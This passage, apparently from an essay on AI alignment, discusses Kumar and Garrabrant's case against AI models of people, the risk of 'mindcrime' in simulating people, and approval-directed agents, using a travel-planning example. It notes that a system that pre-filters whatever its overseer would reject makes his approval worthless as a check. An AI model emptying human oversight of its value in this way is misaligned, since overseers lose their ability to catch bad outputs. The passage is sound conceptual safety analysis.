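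In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued more broadly for AI research that avoids models of people. Mindcrime was one of their reasons, but they put more weight on the value of human approval as an independent check. Suppose 80% of the itineraries that a system proposes are good, and Hugh approves of 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If the system knows nothing about Hugh, his approval raises the chance that an itinerary is good from 80% to 92%. If the system has already removed everything he would reject, he approves of whatever it shows him, so his approval is no longer evidence that an itinerary is good.

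They also worried about bugs. An AI that knows nothing about people and ends up with the wrong goal may waste resources on puzzles. An AI that knows what people care about could do something much worse if a sign error reversed its goal.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that models of people are hard to avoid. A city's transport system has to suit its passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. They think an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video, but today's language models learn from human text. They conclude that developers should model people very well or, if they think doing so is a bad idea, not at all.

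This is a real conflict for Arthur, because predicting Hugh's approval is modelling Hugh. Kumar and Garrabrant give an accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval as an example of a human model. A behaviourist genie could design a faster train, but it couldn't use predicted approval to decide whether Hugh should take it to the wedding. Its designers would have to specify the task without predicting his approval, or ask him.

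One compromise is a system that predicts only some of what people would say. The formula fitted to Hugh's forty ratings is certainly not a person. It would be harder to show that a model contains no mind if it knew enough about people to reject the walk through the railway tunnel. If Christiano's strong claim is right, Arthur can stop at such a model, but under Yudkowsky's stricter standard he can't. The risk of mindcrime therefore comes mainly from demanding complete accuracy.

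Arbital also discusses tolerating a small amount of mindcrime under good conditions. Designers could put a happy simulated person at the centre of an approval-directed agent, tell the agent to avoid repeated simulations where possible, and store the simulated people instead of deleting them. This would reduce the harm, but it would also change the prediction. Arthur needs to predict how upset Hugh would be on the platform, and a simulated Hugh who is never allowed to be unhappy may rate the cheap trains higher than the real Hugh would.
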